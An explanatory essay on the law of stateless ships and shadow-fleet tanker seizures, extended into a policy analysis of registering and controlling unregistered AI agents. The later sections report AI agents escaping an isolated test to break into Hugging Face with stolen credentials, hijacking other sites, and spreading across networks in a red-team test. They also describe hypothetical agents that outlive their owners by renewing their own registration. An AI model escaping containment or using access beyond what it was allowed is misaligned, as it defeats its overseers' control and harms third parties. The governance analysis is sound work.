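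UNCLOS doesn't define "reasonable grounds" for suspecting that a ship is without nationality. A commercial database may be out of date, so a careful navy would ask the named registry before launching a helicopter. A denial from the registry is strong evidence that the ship isn't registered there, but a failure to reply is weaker evidence, since a small registry may be closed for the weekend.

### Does statelessness alone give every state jurisdiction?

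The leading case for the broad view began in 1946, when a British destroyer stopped the *Asya*. The ship was taking more than 700 Jewish immigrants to British-ruled Palestine without permission. It first flew no flag, then raised a Turkish one it had no right to use, and finally a Zionist one, which belonged to no state. A court in Palestine ordered the ship forfeited. Its owner argued that Britain had broken international law by seizing it on the high seas.

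In *Molvan v Attorney-General for Palestine* (1948), the Privy Council, the highest court of appeal for Britain's overseas territories, rejected the argument. It held that freedom of the seas belongs to ships entitled to fly a state's flag. The *Asya* had no flag state whose rights Britain could have infringed.

In *United States v Marino-Garcia* (1982), a federal appeals court went further and held that statelessness itself was a sufficient basis for jurisdiction. It called vessels without nationality "international pariahs". The defendants, crew members of stateless ships carrying marijuana on the high seas, had argued that American law could apply to them only if the smuggling had some connection with the United States. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho writes that any state may likewise enforce its laws against ships that use false flags.

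The best argument for this view is that the law of the high seas protects flag states. If Norway boards a Liberian ship without permission, it interferes with Liberia's exclusive jurisdiction, and Liberia can complain. A stateless ship has no flag state to complain. Requiring every government to prove its own interest could also leave a ship beyond the reach of all of them. An owner who dropped the flag would then be safer from enforcement than one who registered honestly and accepted inspections.

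Other lawyers think a state needs a further connection before it can seize a stateless ship or try the people on board. Robin Churchill and Vaughan Lowe call this the better view in their textbook *The Law of the Sea* (1999). The connection might be the crew's nationality, the ship's destination or harm to the state.

The wording of UNCLOS supports the view that statelessness alone does not let any state seize a ship and prosecute its crew. Under Article 105, any state may seize a pirate ship, arrest the people on board and decide their punishment in its own courts. Article 109 lists the states that may arrest and prosecute unauthorised broadcasters. For stateless vessels, Article 110 grants only a power to visit. A 2000 United Nations protocol on migrant smuggling has a similar gap. It lets a state board and search a stateless boat it suspects of smuggling, but any further measures must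 comply with "relevant domestic and international law". That phrase would add little if statelessness already permitted those measures.

The people on board also have nationalities, even if the ship doesn't. India still has an interest in an Indian sailor after Cameroon deletes his ship from its register. Suppose a stateless ship carrying beer from Europe to Asia meets a warship from a country that bans alcohol. On the broad view, that country could imprison the crew, even though the ship wasn't going anywhere near it. Judges have rarely faced such a case because most prosecutions concern drugs, which almost every country bans.

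Supporters of the broad view can reply that UNCLOS did not need to grant a power that no rule had taken away. Pirate ships may have flag states, so Article 105 had to remove the protection that comes with a flag, which a stateless vessel doesn't have. This is a good answer about the ship but a less convincing one about the crew, whose governments may object to how a foreign court treats them.

The cases don't settle the dispute. The *Asya* was sailing to Palestine to land people there in breach of Palestinian law, so Britain had the connection that the narrow view requires. *Marino-Garcia* rejects the need for a connection, but it is an American court's decision about an American statute. The argument for letting any state act seems strongest for holding a ship until it has a genuine flag, because that interferes little with any other state and leaving the ship at sea endangers everyone nearby.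 Imprisoning a crew member under a distant country's law needs a better justification than the ship's lack of nationality, so the argument for requiring a connection seems strongest there.

### How the United States uses statelessness in drug cases

The Maritime Drug Law Enforcement Act of 1986 applies the broad view. It bans possessing drugs with intent to distribute them on a vessel "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", which it defines to include any vessel without nationality. Prosecutors don't have to show that the drugs were going to the United States.

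The Act also has its own tests for statelessness. A vessel counts as stateless if the person in charge claims no nationality when a US officer asks, or if the country named denies the claim or does not "affirmatively and unequivocally" confirm it. In 2022, Congress added another test for vessels on which nobody admits to being in charge and nothing else indicates a nationality.

The confirmation test is the most controversial. In 2015 the US Coast Guard stopped a speedboat in the western Caribbean, and its master said it was Costa Rican. Costa Rica could neither confirm nor deny this, so the United States treated the boat as stateless and prosecuted the crew. But a country may fail to confirm a registration because its records are poor, or because its law gives small boats nationality without registration, so the boat could be stateless under the American statute but Costa Rican under international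 law.

One challenge rests on Article I of the US Constitution, which lets Congress punish "Felonies committed on the high Seas". Defendants argue that international law limits this power, so Congress can't create jurisdiction over a foreign boat by calling it stateless. A panel of the federal appeals court in Boston accepted a version of this argument in the Costa Rican case, *United States v Dávila-Reyes*, in 2022. The full court set the ruling aside in 2023 and upheld the convictions without deciding whether the confirmation test is constitutional.

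The appeals court in Atlanta, which covers Florida and hears many of these cases, has been less receptive. In *United States v Alfonso* (2024) and *United States v Canario-Vilomar* (2025), it held that international law doesn't limit Congress's power over felonies at sea. It had set one limit in *United States v Bellaizac-Hurtado* (2012), when it threw out convictions for drug trafficking in Panama's territorial waters because those waters weren't the high seas.

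Defendants also argue that trying them in the United States violates the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process if their conduct had no connection to the country. The appeals court for the western states has required such a connection for foreign-registered ships, but it held in *United States v Caicedo* (1995) that none is needed for stateless ships. It reasoned that people who sail without a flag can't expect the protection that a flag provides.

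Under the Act, a defendant can't use a breach of international law as a defence, and only a foreign government can raise the complaint. A crew member on a boat that no country claims may therefore have nobody to raise it. This rule puts the reasoning of *Molvan* into statute.

The Act doesn't help much with the shadow fleet because it covers drugs, not oil. Even a government that accepts the broad view needs its own law to make the conduct illegal and let its officers or courts act.

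### What happened to the tankers

European countries had seized nine suspected shadow-fleet tankers in 2026 by late June, according to GDN Online (2026), while the EU's Mediterranean mission had inspected another three without seizing them. By December there had been more than a dozen seizures. The table compares some of the boardings.

| Ship | Who boarded it, where and when | Reason for boarding | What followed |
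|---|---|---|---|
| *Soufia 1* | EU mission, Arabian Sea, December 2026 | Suspected lack of nationality | Sailed on |
| *Toa Payoh* | EU mission, Mediterranean, August 2026 | Doubtful claim to Cameroon's flag | Sailed on |
| *Davina* | US forces, Indian Ocean, June 2026 | False claim to a Curaçao registration | Reported as seized |
| *Tagor* | French navy, Atlantic, May 2026 | Suspected false flag | Seized |
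| *Smyrtos* | British forces, English Channel, June 2026 | Removal from Cameroon's register | Still at anchor in December; captain charged |

In March 2026, EU governments authorized their Mediterranean mission, Operation IRINI, to verify flags, and it first used that power in May. ATALANTA received the same authority in July. Neither mission seems able to do more. The Italian team that boarded the *Toa Payoh* collected evidence and left. According to The Maritime Executive's *Italian Forces Board Falsely-Flagged Shadow Fleet Tanker*, an official said the EU's naval force had no authority to detain such tankers. The next day the ship was off Libya, heading for the Turkish Straits.

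These releases are weak evidence for the narrow view of jurisdiction, because a naval mission has to obey its mandate even if international law would allow more. The missions did collect useful information. ATALANTA indicated that what it gathered could support new sanctions, or action by officials at the ship's next port.

American forces have kept more of the ships they boarded. The US command for the Indian and Pacific Oceans described the *Davina* operation as a "right-of-visit boarding" of a stateless vessel, and The Maritime Executive counts it as the third stateless tanker the command had reported seizing since mid-April, after the *Tifani* and the *Majestic X*. The United States was also blockading Iranian shipping at the time, but the law of blockade is separate from the right of visit. The *Davina* had left the Gulf before the blockade began, which may be why the command relied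 on the ship's lack of nationality.

Even after seizing a ship or its oil, the US government normally needs a court to order forfeiture before it can take ownership. In earlier cases over Iranian oil, prosecutors relied on a statute about the assets of terrorist organisations, which doesn't depend on the ship's flag. In December 2026 a federal judge in Washington dismissed a forfeiture claim against a tanker that US forces had seized off Venezuela a year earlier, according to The Maritime Executive's *Court Dismisses US Forfeiture Claim for Oil Tanker Seized off Venezuela* (2026).

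The French navy seized the tanker *Deyna*, which was using Mozambique's flag, in the western Mediterranean in March (The Star, *France boards tanker it says is linked to Russian shadow fleet*, 2026). It later boarded and seized another tanker, the *Tagor*, more than 400 nautical miles out in the Atlantic (Loesel, *France seizes suspected Russian shadow fleet vessel*, 2026). French prosecutors have an advantage because French law makes it an offence for a master to fail to prove a ship's nationality. They investigated that offence and a refusal to obey orders after the navy detained the *Boracay* in the autumn of 2025.

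The penalties have been modest. By mid-June 2026 a French court had sentenced one captain in absentia, and France had released the others with fines, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Court Holds Captain of Shadow Fleet Tanker for Trial*. Sweden released several captains because prosecutors found it hard to prove that they knew their papers were false. Punishing captains for false flags is difficult because the owner usually obtains the certificate, and a convincing forgery could deceive the captain as well as the inspector.

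In January 2026, Germany used the simpler method of turning a ship away. Federal police inspected the tanker *Tavian*, which had forged identifiers, and Germany refused it access to the Baltic, gCaptain reports. The tanker turned back towards the Norwegian Sea. Germany did not have to store its oil or try its master, but the tanker remained free to trade elsewhere.

### The *Smyrtos*

Royal Marines and National Crime Agency officers boarded the *Smyrtos* early on 14 June 2026. The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026) cites Article 110 as the legal basis but also places the boarding in British territorial waters, where that article doesn't apply. Britain has its own authority there, subject to the right of foreign ships to pass through peacefully.

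Statelessness could still matter, because Article 17 gives that right of passage to "ships of all States", and a ship that belongs to no state arguably doesn't have it. According to Morgan, the navy first used the right of visit, and the National Crime Agency then used domestic powers once it had confirmed that the ship was stateless. In March the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had authorised British forces and police to stop sanctioned ships in British waters.

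Prosecutors charged the captain, Ajay Pant, with a sanctions offence rather than with sailing without a flag. The charge, under regulation 46Z9B of Britain's Russia sanctions rules, concerns carrying certain oil products by sea to and between foreign countries (Khanna, 2026, *Indian Captain Ajay Pant's Sanctions Case Hearing Concludes In London*). Pant has pleaded not guilty, and further hearings are due in December and January. The court has restricted reporting of the case.

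The location probably matters more to the charge than the flag. The 2018 Act under which Britain makes sanctions covers anyone's conduct in British territorial waters, but elsewhere it covers only British people and companies. If the Marines had boarded the same tanker in the middle of the Atlantic, they might have had a stronger claim to the right of visit, but prosecutors would have found it harder to charge an Indian captain. The location therefore gave Britain the kind of connection the narrow view requires, and the case doesn't test whether Britain could have prosecuted without one.

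### What the Paris meeting decided

France and Britain invited about 40 countries to Paris on 4 December 2026 to discuss the shadow fleet. The participants who backed the joint statement agreed to coordinate more boardings and inspections within the limits of UNCLOS, share intelligence and develop common ways of operating, according to gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026). Some also plan to require tankers crossing their waters to report their insurance. The governments promised to work for tighter rules on flag states.

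They neither created a new power to seize ships nor set a timetable for operations. EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers* lists the EU and 17 states, including Ukraine, as signatories. The two hosts bring the total to 19 states, fewer than gCaptain's headline suggests. The United States sent a team but isn't on the list. Denmark and Sweden, whose coasts border the narrow straits that tankers use to leave the Baltic, aren't on it either.

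Noovo Info's *Les Européens «déterminés» à renforcer la lutte contre la «flotte fantôme» russe* (2026) reports a further agreement to extend sanctions to maritime services and to the captains of shadow fleet ships. Sanctions on captains would make crews harder to recruit, though they could punish people with little control over the cargo.

More boardings will need more ships and sailors, and European navies are short of both, according to MarineLink's *Western Allies Consider More Ship Boardings to Disrupt Russian Shadow Fleet* (2026). These navies may also encounter Russian forces. When Estonia tried to divert a suspected shadow-fleet tanker in May 2025, Russia sent a fighter jet.

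### What the crew and owner keep

People on a ship keep their rights when the ship loses its nationality. In 2002 the French navy boarded the *Winner*, a Cambodian ship suspected of carrying cocaine, and confined its crew during a 13-day voyage to Brest. In *Medvedyev v France* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that the crew had rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, even on the high seas, because France had full control of them. The court found that France had violated their right to liberty because Cambodia's consent to the boarding did not give a clear enough legal basis for detaining them.

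The *Winner* had a flag state, so the ruling doesn't directly cover stateless ships, but its reasoning seems to apply to them. If a flag state's permission to board didn't clearly authorise detaining the crew, the lack of a flag state can hardly do so. A European government that detains a stateless ship's crew should be able to cite a published law that allows it.

International law also limits the force a state may use against a ship. In the *Saiga* case, Guinea's officers had fired live ammunition at a slow, unarmed tanker. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state must avoid force where it can and otherwise use no more than is reasonable and necessary. It based this partly on considerations of humanity, which don't depend on a ship's registration.

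The *Smyrtos* shows how hard a seizure can be on seafarers. Lawyers for its captain, Pant, told the court that he was an employee with no choice over the route or cargo. Britain initially held the other 24 people aboard, from India and Georgia, on the ship. A court later refused Pant bail because it feared that Russia might help him flee, according to FleetLeaks' *UK Detains Indian Captain of Russian 'Shadow Fleet' Tanker* (2026). Steve Yandell of the International Transport Workers' Federation objected that seafarers often don't know their ship is carrying sanctioned oil.

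A ship without nationality still belongs to its owner, because nationality and ownership are separate. A navy that boards a stateless tanker can't simply treat it as abandoned and claim it. To confiscate the ship, a government needs a law that allows it and, in most countries, a court order. The owner of the *Asya*, for example, was able to take the case to the Privy Council.

A stateless ship has no flag state to bring a claim on behalf of everyone harmed by a wrongful seizure. In May 2026, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Equatorial Guinea to pay the Marshall Islands more than €14 million for unlawfully seizing the tanker *Heroic Idun* and detaining its crew, according to *ITLOS Ruling* (Smith, 2026). The Marshall Islands could bring the claim because it was the flag state. If a stateless tanker with Indian and Georgian sailors were wrongfully seized, India and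 Georgia might each have to claim for their own sailors, and a third country for the owner. Any of them might decide that a claim wasn't worth the trouble.

The duty to rescue also applies to people aboard stateless ships. Article 98 of UNCLOS requires every state to make the masters of its ships help anyone they find in danger at sea, if they can do so without serious danger to their own ship. Treaties on search and rescue require this help regardless of a person's nationality or legal status. A warship that finds a stateless tanker sinking must try to save its crew, even if the tanker is under sanctions.

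### The power to identify and the power to stop

By December, Britain had held the *Smyrtos* for more than five months. It lay off Weymouth with about 113,400 tonnes of Russian crude on board (Schuler, 2026, *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil*). The government holds the owners responsible for maintenance, wages and food, but hasn't clarified who would pay to unload the oil safely. Local people worry about a winter storm. As of 11 November, Britain hadn't used its new boarding power on any other ship.

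A navy can verify a flag in a few hours, as the EU's missions have shown. To stop the ship from trading, the navy's government needs an offence to charge or a ground for forfeiture, somewhere safe to keep a large and possibly decrepit tanker, and money to maintain it for months or years. The broad view of jurisdiction would remove one legal obstacle, but the other obstacles would remain.

Identification may still hurt the trade by making insurers and buyers more cautious. Britain's Foreign Office estimates that sanctions by Britain and its partners have forced about 200 shadow-fleet ships to anchor or stop trading, and that tankers under British sanctions loaded 28 per cent less oil in the following year. Yet sanctioned shadow-fleet tankers carried 69 per cent of Russia's seaborne crude exports in October 2026, according to the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, whose figure Schuler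 cites.

Owners can also respond to the boardings by getting a real flag. Ukraine warns that more of these tankers are moving to the Russian register, EU Insider reports, and the Russian navy has begun to escort some of them. A tanker with a genuine Russian registration isn't stateless, so a foreign warship can no longer board it on that ground, even if the hull, owner and oil haven't changed.

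## How should an unregistered AI agent be treated?

A warship that meets a ship without nationality may board it and check its papers. There is no such settled rule for unregistered AI agents. A government that made registration compulsory would have to decide what to do about unregistered agents, many of which would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

### Why an agent might have no valid registration

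An unregistered agent may be exempt, like one a student runs at home to sort photographs, or its principal may have forgotten to renew its registration. It may present a false credential, or its principal may be hiding. There may be no principal left. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death.

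Some writers call an agent an "orphan" if its guardian has disappeared, and "escaped" if it acts beyond its owner's control. An escaped agent may have a valid registration and a principal who is trying to stop it, so registration doesn't solve the problem.

A business often can't tell these cases apart, because an exempt agent, an agent with a hidden principal and a person using a website may all arrive without a credential. The first steps in the table are inferences from the maritime cases.

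| Kind of agent | What a check would probably show | Nearest maritime case | Reasonable first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | No credential | A small boat that doesn't need to register | Ask who the principal is if the transaction is large |
| Lapsed | An expired credential and an old entry in the register | The *Saiga*, whose provisional certificate had expired | Tell the principal and allow a short time to renew |
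| False credential | A signature or entry that doesn't match | A ship under a false flag | Refuse the transaction and tell the registrar |
| Hidden principal | No credential and no answer to questions | A speedboat on which nobody admits to being in charge | Refuse anything that could do serious harm |
| No principal left | Perhaps a valid credential, but no reply from the principal | An abandoned ship | Stop new transactions and look for an heir |

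An agent can carry a false credential even if its principal is honest. A small firm might buy an agent from a supplier that forged the registration, much as a captain may sail with a certificate that the owner bought from a fake registry.

### Small boats and small agents

Under Article 94 of UNCLOS, a state's register doesn't have to include ships that international rules exclude because of their small size. In Britain, a boat under 24 metres long, other than a fishing boat, can have British nationality without registration if its owners qualify. The exemption covers only registration, so a dinghy at sea still has to follow the rules for avoiding collisions.

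Length is a fair guide to the harm a boat can do, since a small boat can't spill much oil. Agents have no equally good measure. A small model with a company's bank password could do more damage than a large one that summarises articles. An agent's lifespan is no better a guide than its size. The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 worked through a swarm of short-lived computing environments, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

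A threshold based on what an agent can do to other people would make more sense. A hobbyist's agent could be exempt as long as it spent little, signed no contracts, changed nothing on other people's systems and couldn't copy itself to new computers.

If agents had to register only above a spending threshold, some principals would try to stay under it. Shipbuilders design some cargo ships at 499 gross tons because many safety rules start at 500. Similarly, if the threshold were $1,000 a month, a principal could run 50 agents that each spend $900, and so spend $45,000 a month without registering. The threshold should apply to the combined spending of a principal's agents.

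Researchers need to create and discard many agents, and registering each one would be a nuisance with little benefit if the agents can't reach anyone outside the laboratory. But OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test in an environment that was supposed to be highly isolated. An exemption for research agents would probably have covered them until they got out. A laboratory that uses the exemption should at least have to keep its own list of test agents and their records, and hand both over if an agent escapes.

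Short-lived sub-agents could share the registration of the agent that created them, just as a ship's lifeboats don't need flags of their own. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI*, each sub-agent gets a credential derived from its parent's, and that credential can't grant wider powers than the parent has. The registry lists the sub-agent under its parent, so investigators can still identify the responsible person after the sub-agent no longer exists.

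### From a question to a seizure

Leibo and colleagues cite the economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities managed shared resources better when they had penalties of varying severity. They think the same may hold for AI. The table lists five responses to an unregistered agent, from mildest to most severe. Most of the legal powers these responses rely on already exist for other purposes, but it is an inference that they could be used against agents.

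| Response | Who would act | Legal authority | How the principal could challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for identification | Any business the agent deals with | Its terms of service, or a new duty to check | Produce a credential or show that the agent is exempt |
| Refuse service | The same business | Its general freedom to choose customers, within discrimination and access laws | Complain to the business, then to an independent reviewer |
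| Freeze funds | A bank for a short hold, a court for a longer one | The account's terms or laws on financial crime | Ask the court to lift the freeze |
| Order a host to suspend the agent | A court, at the request of a regulator or victim | An injunction, or a new power in statute | An early hearing, then an appeal |
| Seize assets | Court officers | A judgment or a forfeiture law | Claim the property in court, then appeal |

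A missing registration usually wouldn't be enough to justify the last three responses. In Britain, for example, police can ask a magistrates' court to freeze a bank account if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the money came from crime or is meant for it. The freeze can last up to two years, and anyone it affects can ask the court to lift it. An unregistered agent's account wouldn't meet that test unless there were signs of a crime, or Parliament made trading without registration a crime.

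Courts can act against computer systems even when nobody knows who runs them. In 2010 Microsoft sued the unidentified operators of Waledac, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Before the operators knew about the case, a US federal court ordered the company that ran the .com registry to disable 277 domains they were using. Someone harmed by an agent whose principal is hidden could use the same approach, provided that the court had jurisdiction over the agent's host.

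American rules also protect the absent party. An order made without notice normally lasts no more than 14 days, the other side can ask the court to dissolve it on two days' notice, and the applicant usually has to put up money in case the order proves wrong. Those protections would suit agents too, but a court may take days to act, and an agent can do damage in minutes. So the host would need a contractual right to pause an agent immediately on evidence of harm, and a duty to tell the principal why.

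A pause is better than deletion because it preserves the agent's records for investigators, and the host can reverse it if the suspicion was wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI* also provides for narrowing an agent's powers when a complete stop would cause significant loss. For example, an agent that buys medicines for a care home might keep the power to repeat existing orders but lose the power to sign up new suppliers.

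### Is a missing registration enough to justify a shutdown?

Shutting down every unregistered agent would be simple and would give principals a strong reason to register. It would also stop some dangerous agents before they did harm, which a slower procedure might fail to do.

But registration is a poor guide to danger. An agent is no more harmful the day after its registration expires than the day before, and a fraudster may have registered an agent with a lax registrar. The main argument for letting any state seize a stateless ship is that otherwise nobody could act against it. That argument is much weaker for software running on a server in a country with its own police and courts.

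A missing registration should therefore justify inquiry, as it does under the right of visit at sea. Where the law requires registration, its absence should also justify refusing service. Shutting an agent down should require more, such as evidence of harm, or a principal's refusal to come forward when the agent could do serious damage. A false credential comes closer to justifying a shutdown because somebody has lied, but the principal should get a quick chance to show that a supplier was responsible.

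Leibo and colleagues discuss a much harsher model, based on medieval outlawry. Courts could declare a person an outlaw, who then lost the law's protection and could be legally punished by others. In a modern version, a registrar would revoke a harmful agent's registration, other agents would have to refuse to deal with it or risk penalties, and the system could reward people for seizing the agent's assets.

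Refusing to deal with an unregistered agent is reasonable, but rewarding private seizure of its assets would be dangerous. Thieves would have an incentive to get agents removed from the registry, and a registrar's mistake could cost an honest principal everything in the agent's account before anyone corrected it. The law of the sea doesn't reward private seizure even of stateless ships, which still belong to their owners.

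Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens to contracts an unregistered agent has already made. If the contracts had no legal effect, like an A-corp's acts without its certificate, a wholesaler that had delivered the coffee couldn't claim the price. It would be fairer to let the wholesaler enforce the contract against the principal, but stop the principal from enforcing it until the agent was registered.

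### How many people would the checks stop by mistake?

Suppose websites receive 10 million sessions without credentials, of which 100,000 (1 per cent) come from agents and 9.9 million from people. If a detector catches 95 per cent of the agents and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the people, it stops 95,000 agents and 198,000 people, so about two-thirds of its stops are mistakes.

This happens because there are 99 people for every agent, so even a small error rate among people can produce more wrong stops than correct ones. For most of its stops to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than about 0.96 per cent of people.

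Some of the 95,000 agents would also be exempt. If four in five were exempt, only 19,000 of the 293,000 stops, or about 6.5 per cent, would involve an agent that should have registered.

These figures would be tolerable if a stop meant only a request for identification. Suppose the sites ask everyone the detector flags to take a second test, which 98 per cent of the people pass and only 10 per cent of the agents pass by cheating. The sites would then refuse 85,500 agents and 3,960 people, so about 96 per cent of those refused would be agents. If the sites refused service after the first flag, they would turn away 198,000 people.

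Navies may owe compensation for an unfounded boarding even if their suspicion was reasonable, so they have a reason to be careful. If websites similarly owed $5 to each person they wrongly refused, acting on the first flag would cost them $990,000, or about $10.42 for each agent they stopped. With the second test, they would owe $19,800.

Courts apply a different rule when a private claimant wrongly arrests a ship. In England, the shipowner can recover damages only if the claimant acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. This rule protects honest claimants, but the shipowner bears the cost of their mistakes.

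The rule on boardings seems better when a regulator freezes an account or has a host suspend an agent. These steps can ruin a small business, and the principal can do little to prevent a mistake. The regulator chose to act, so it should pay for the mistake. A delay of a few seconds for an identity check doesn't merit compensation, and websites might stop checking if they had to pay for every delay.

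### Suing the ship itself

Compensation is harder to arrange when the agent caused the harm and nobody answers for it. Leibo and colleagues propose borrowing the action in rem, a legal action against a thing, which lets a court arrest a ship and decide a claim against it.

Suppose a company sells fuel to a ship and never gets paid. The owner is a shell company in a country whose courts won't help. In the United States, the supplier can proceed as follows:

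1. The supplier files a claim against the ship in a port where it is lying.
2. The court issues a warrant, and a marshal arrests the ship so that it can't leave.
3. The owner usually comes forward with a bond or an insurer's guarantee, and the ship can sail while the case continues.
4. If nobody comes forward, the court can sell the ship and pay the supplier and other claimants from the proceeds.

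The supplier never has to find the owner. An owner who wants the ship back has to come to court.

Leibo and colleagues see this as treating the ship as a legal person, and would extend a form of personhood to ownerless agents so that victims have someone to sue. American courts have often described ships that way. But in *The Indian Grace (No 2)* in 1997, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the real defendant is the shipowner. Ship arrest works under both theories because the court controls something valuable. A court could therefore seize an agent's money without first deciding that the agent is a person.

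Personhood would also leave practical gaps. In the abstract that Marginal Revolution published, Shruti Rajagopalan warns that personhood alone would supply "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation". Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but each acts through human officeholders whom a court can question and replace, and an ownerless agent has no such officeholders. A court could appoint a custodian to preserve the agent's records and deal with claims, but someone would have to pay the custodian.

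### Does an agent have anything to seize?

A ship is worth something, at least as scrap, and can be in only one port at a time, but an agent may have no resale value. If it runs on a model anyone can download for free, a court that seized the software would get only a copy of something potential buyers could already have.

An unregistered agent can also be hard to arrest because copies of it may be running in several places. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a test by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities in AI models. The researchers made each computer trivially easy to break into, and in four of five trials an openly available model spread to all eight computers on a network, so a court that arrested one copy would have left seven running. The test is weak evidence of how easily a model could spread across well-defended computers, but an agent with rented servers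 in several countries could pose the same problem without breaking into anything.

Money is a better target. In 2020 the US government brought a case called *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin* over coins linked to Silk Road, an online drug market. The government had custody of the coins because the person holding them agreed to surrender them. A court can name digital money as the defendant, but it can't move the money unless someone hands over the key or a business within the court's reach controls the account.

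Leibo and colleagues suggest another asset, the agent's registered title, representing its right to trade. A court could take the title away but would struggle to turn it into compensation. If a new registration cost $500, nobody would pay more than that for the title of an agent with a record of causing harm, unless loyal customers came with it. An agent that never registered would have no title for a court to take.

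They also suggest requiring agents to have capital or insurance before they trade, and compare this to the peculium, a fund that a Roman slave owner could set aside for a slave's business dealings. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. Suppose an agent with a $20,000 deposit and $3,000 in its account causes a loss of $50,000. The victim could recover $23,000 and would have to pursue the principal or an insurer for the other $27,000. If there were no principal, only an insurer could cover that $27,000, which is more than the arrest would recover.

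*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes putting each AI system in an operating company owned by a human-controlled holding company. Brensing is developing a pilot with limited companies in the EU. The holding company would outlive its founder only if someone kept running it.

Agents may be ownerless in practice more often than in law. If an agent is property, as a ship is, it passes to the owner's heirs. In England, the property of a dissolved company generally goes to the Crown. A court could notify the heirs or the Crown and let them decide whether to defend the case or shut the agent down. If an agent's maker never identified themselves, the only asset a court could seize may be the money the agent keeps with a bank or cryptocurrency exchange.

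### Letting the credential run out

*Law at the Speed of AI* instead proposes a registry that refuses to enter an agent without an identified legal person behind it. If a registered agent later loses its principal, its credential eventually expires and businesses in the scheme stop dealing with it. The terms that govern the agent can also include a "call-home" clause, which requires it to make contact at set intervals and ends its authority if it misses too many check-ins.

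Expiry has an advantage over revocation because an expiry date is on the credential from the start, whereas news of a revocation has to reach every business. Under the common law, a principal who has presented an agent as authorised may remain bound to someone who deals with it in good faith without knowing that its authority has ended.

The delay depends on how long credentials last. If one lasts 90 days and the principal dies ten days after renewing it, the agent could trade for another 80 days. A one-week credential would shorten the delay, but the business could come to a halt if the principal spent two weeks in hospital. A warning and a short period with reduced powers would help.

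Renewal also has to depend on a person. The agent in Leibo and colleagues' example could keep its registration for years after its owner's death if its call went to a server that replied automatically and the renewal fee came from its own account. The registrar would need to check periodically that someone was still responsible, perhaps through the national digital identity systems that *Law at the Speed of AI* would link to the registry.

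A register could use expiring credentials to limit future harm and actions in rem to compensate victims of past harm. If an agent's credential expired and nobody replied, the registrar could hold the agent's deposit for a fixed period so that victims had time to claim. Neither measure would do much about an agent that stole its computing power and kept no money.

### What would registration have changed at Hugging Face?

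When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July 2026, it had told law enforcement but didn't know which AI model had carried it out. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI said they had been looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability, and had got in partly by using stolen credentials.

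Registration probably wouldn't have prevented this, since an agent that breaks in has no reason to present a credential of its own. It might have identified OpenAI sooner if the agents had carried an identifier they couldn't remove, but agents that could escape an isolated test might have found a way around that too. The five days made little difference to stopping the attack because, by OpenAI's account, Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its systems when the two companies made contact.

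OpenAI may not have known where its agents were. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that the company was unaware until Hugging Face published its announcement. OpenAI says its security team found the unusual activity internally. Both could be true if the team noticed something wrong before it knew who the victim was. Either way, a register that named OpenAI as the principal would have told Hugging Face whom to contact, but OpenAI might not have been able to explain what was happening.

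Once OpenAI had come forward, authorities could use ordinary law against it. California sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

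Hugging Face has chosen not to sue. Its chief executive cited a lack of resources and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. A victim that can't afford to sue gains little from knowing the defendant's name and address. A deposit or compulsory insurance might have helped more than registration.

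A duty to report incidents might have helped most. *Media Monitor* reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and a coding platform in May, and that OpenAI disclosed this only after outside researchers found out. California's complaint alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require reports of disasters, such as those that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A registrar could make prompt reports of smaller escapes a condition of registration. Such a rule might have given other companies a warning before July.

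All of this would work less well against a principal who wanted to hide. Hugging Face first thought the attacker might be using an unrestricted open-weight model. If that had been true, no developer would have been watching the model's activity, and the attacker would have had good reason to stay off the register. Investigators would have had to rely on the traces the agents left with hosts and other online services.

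## How do AI agents differ from ships, and would another model fit better?

Agents leave traces on their hosts' computers, which are always in some country, while a ship on the high seas is in none. This and other differences weaken the comparison between ships and agents, though some also strengthen the case for a register. Drones and internet domain names are cheaper and far more numerous than ships, and both already have registers that an agent register could copy.

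### Agents have no high seas

If an agent runs in a data centre in Frankfurt, a German court can order the host to stop it, regardless of who its principal is or whether it is registered. Even a server on a satellite would have a responsible state, because the 1967 Outer Space Treaty gives jurisdiction over a space object to the state that registered it. The rules on stateless vessels are therefore of little use for agents.

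The difficulty with AI agents is that several states may have jurisdiction at once, each only over the copies running on its territory, whereas a flag state's order binds the whole ship. This favours a register, because a single suspension could take effect with every gatekeeper that checks the register, in any country.

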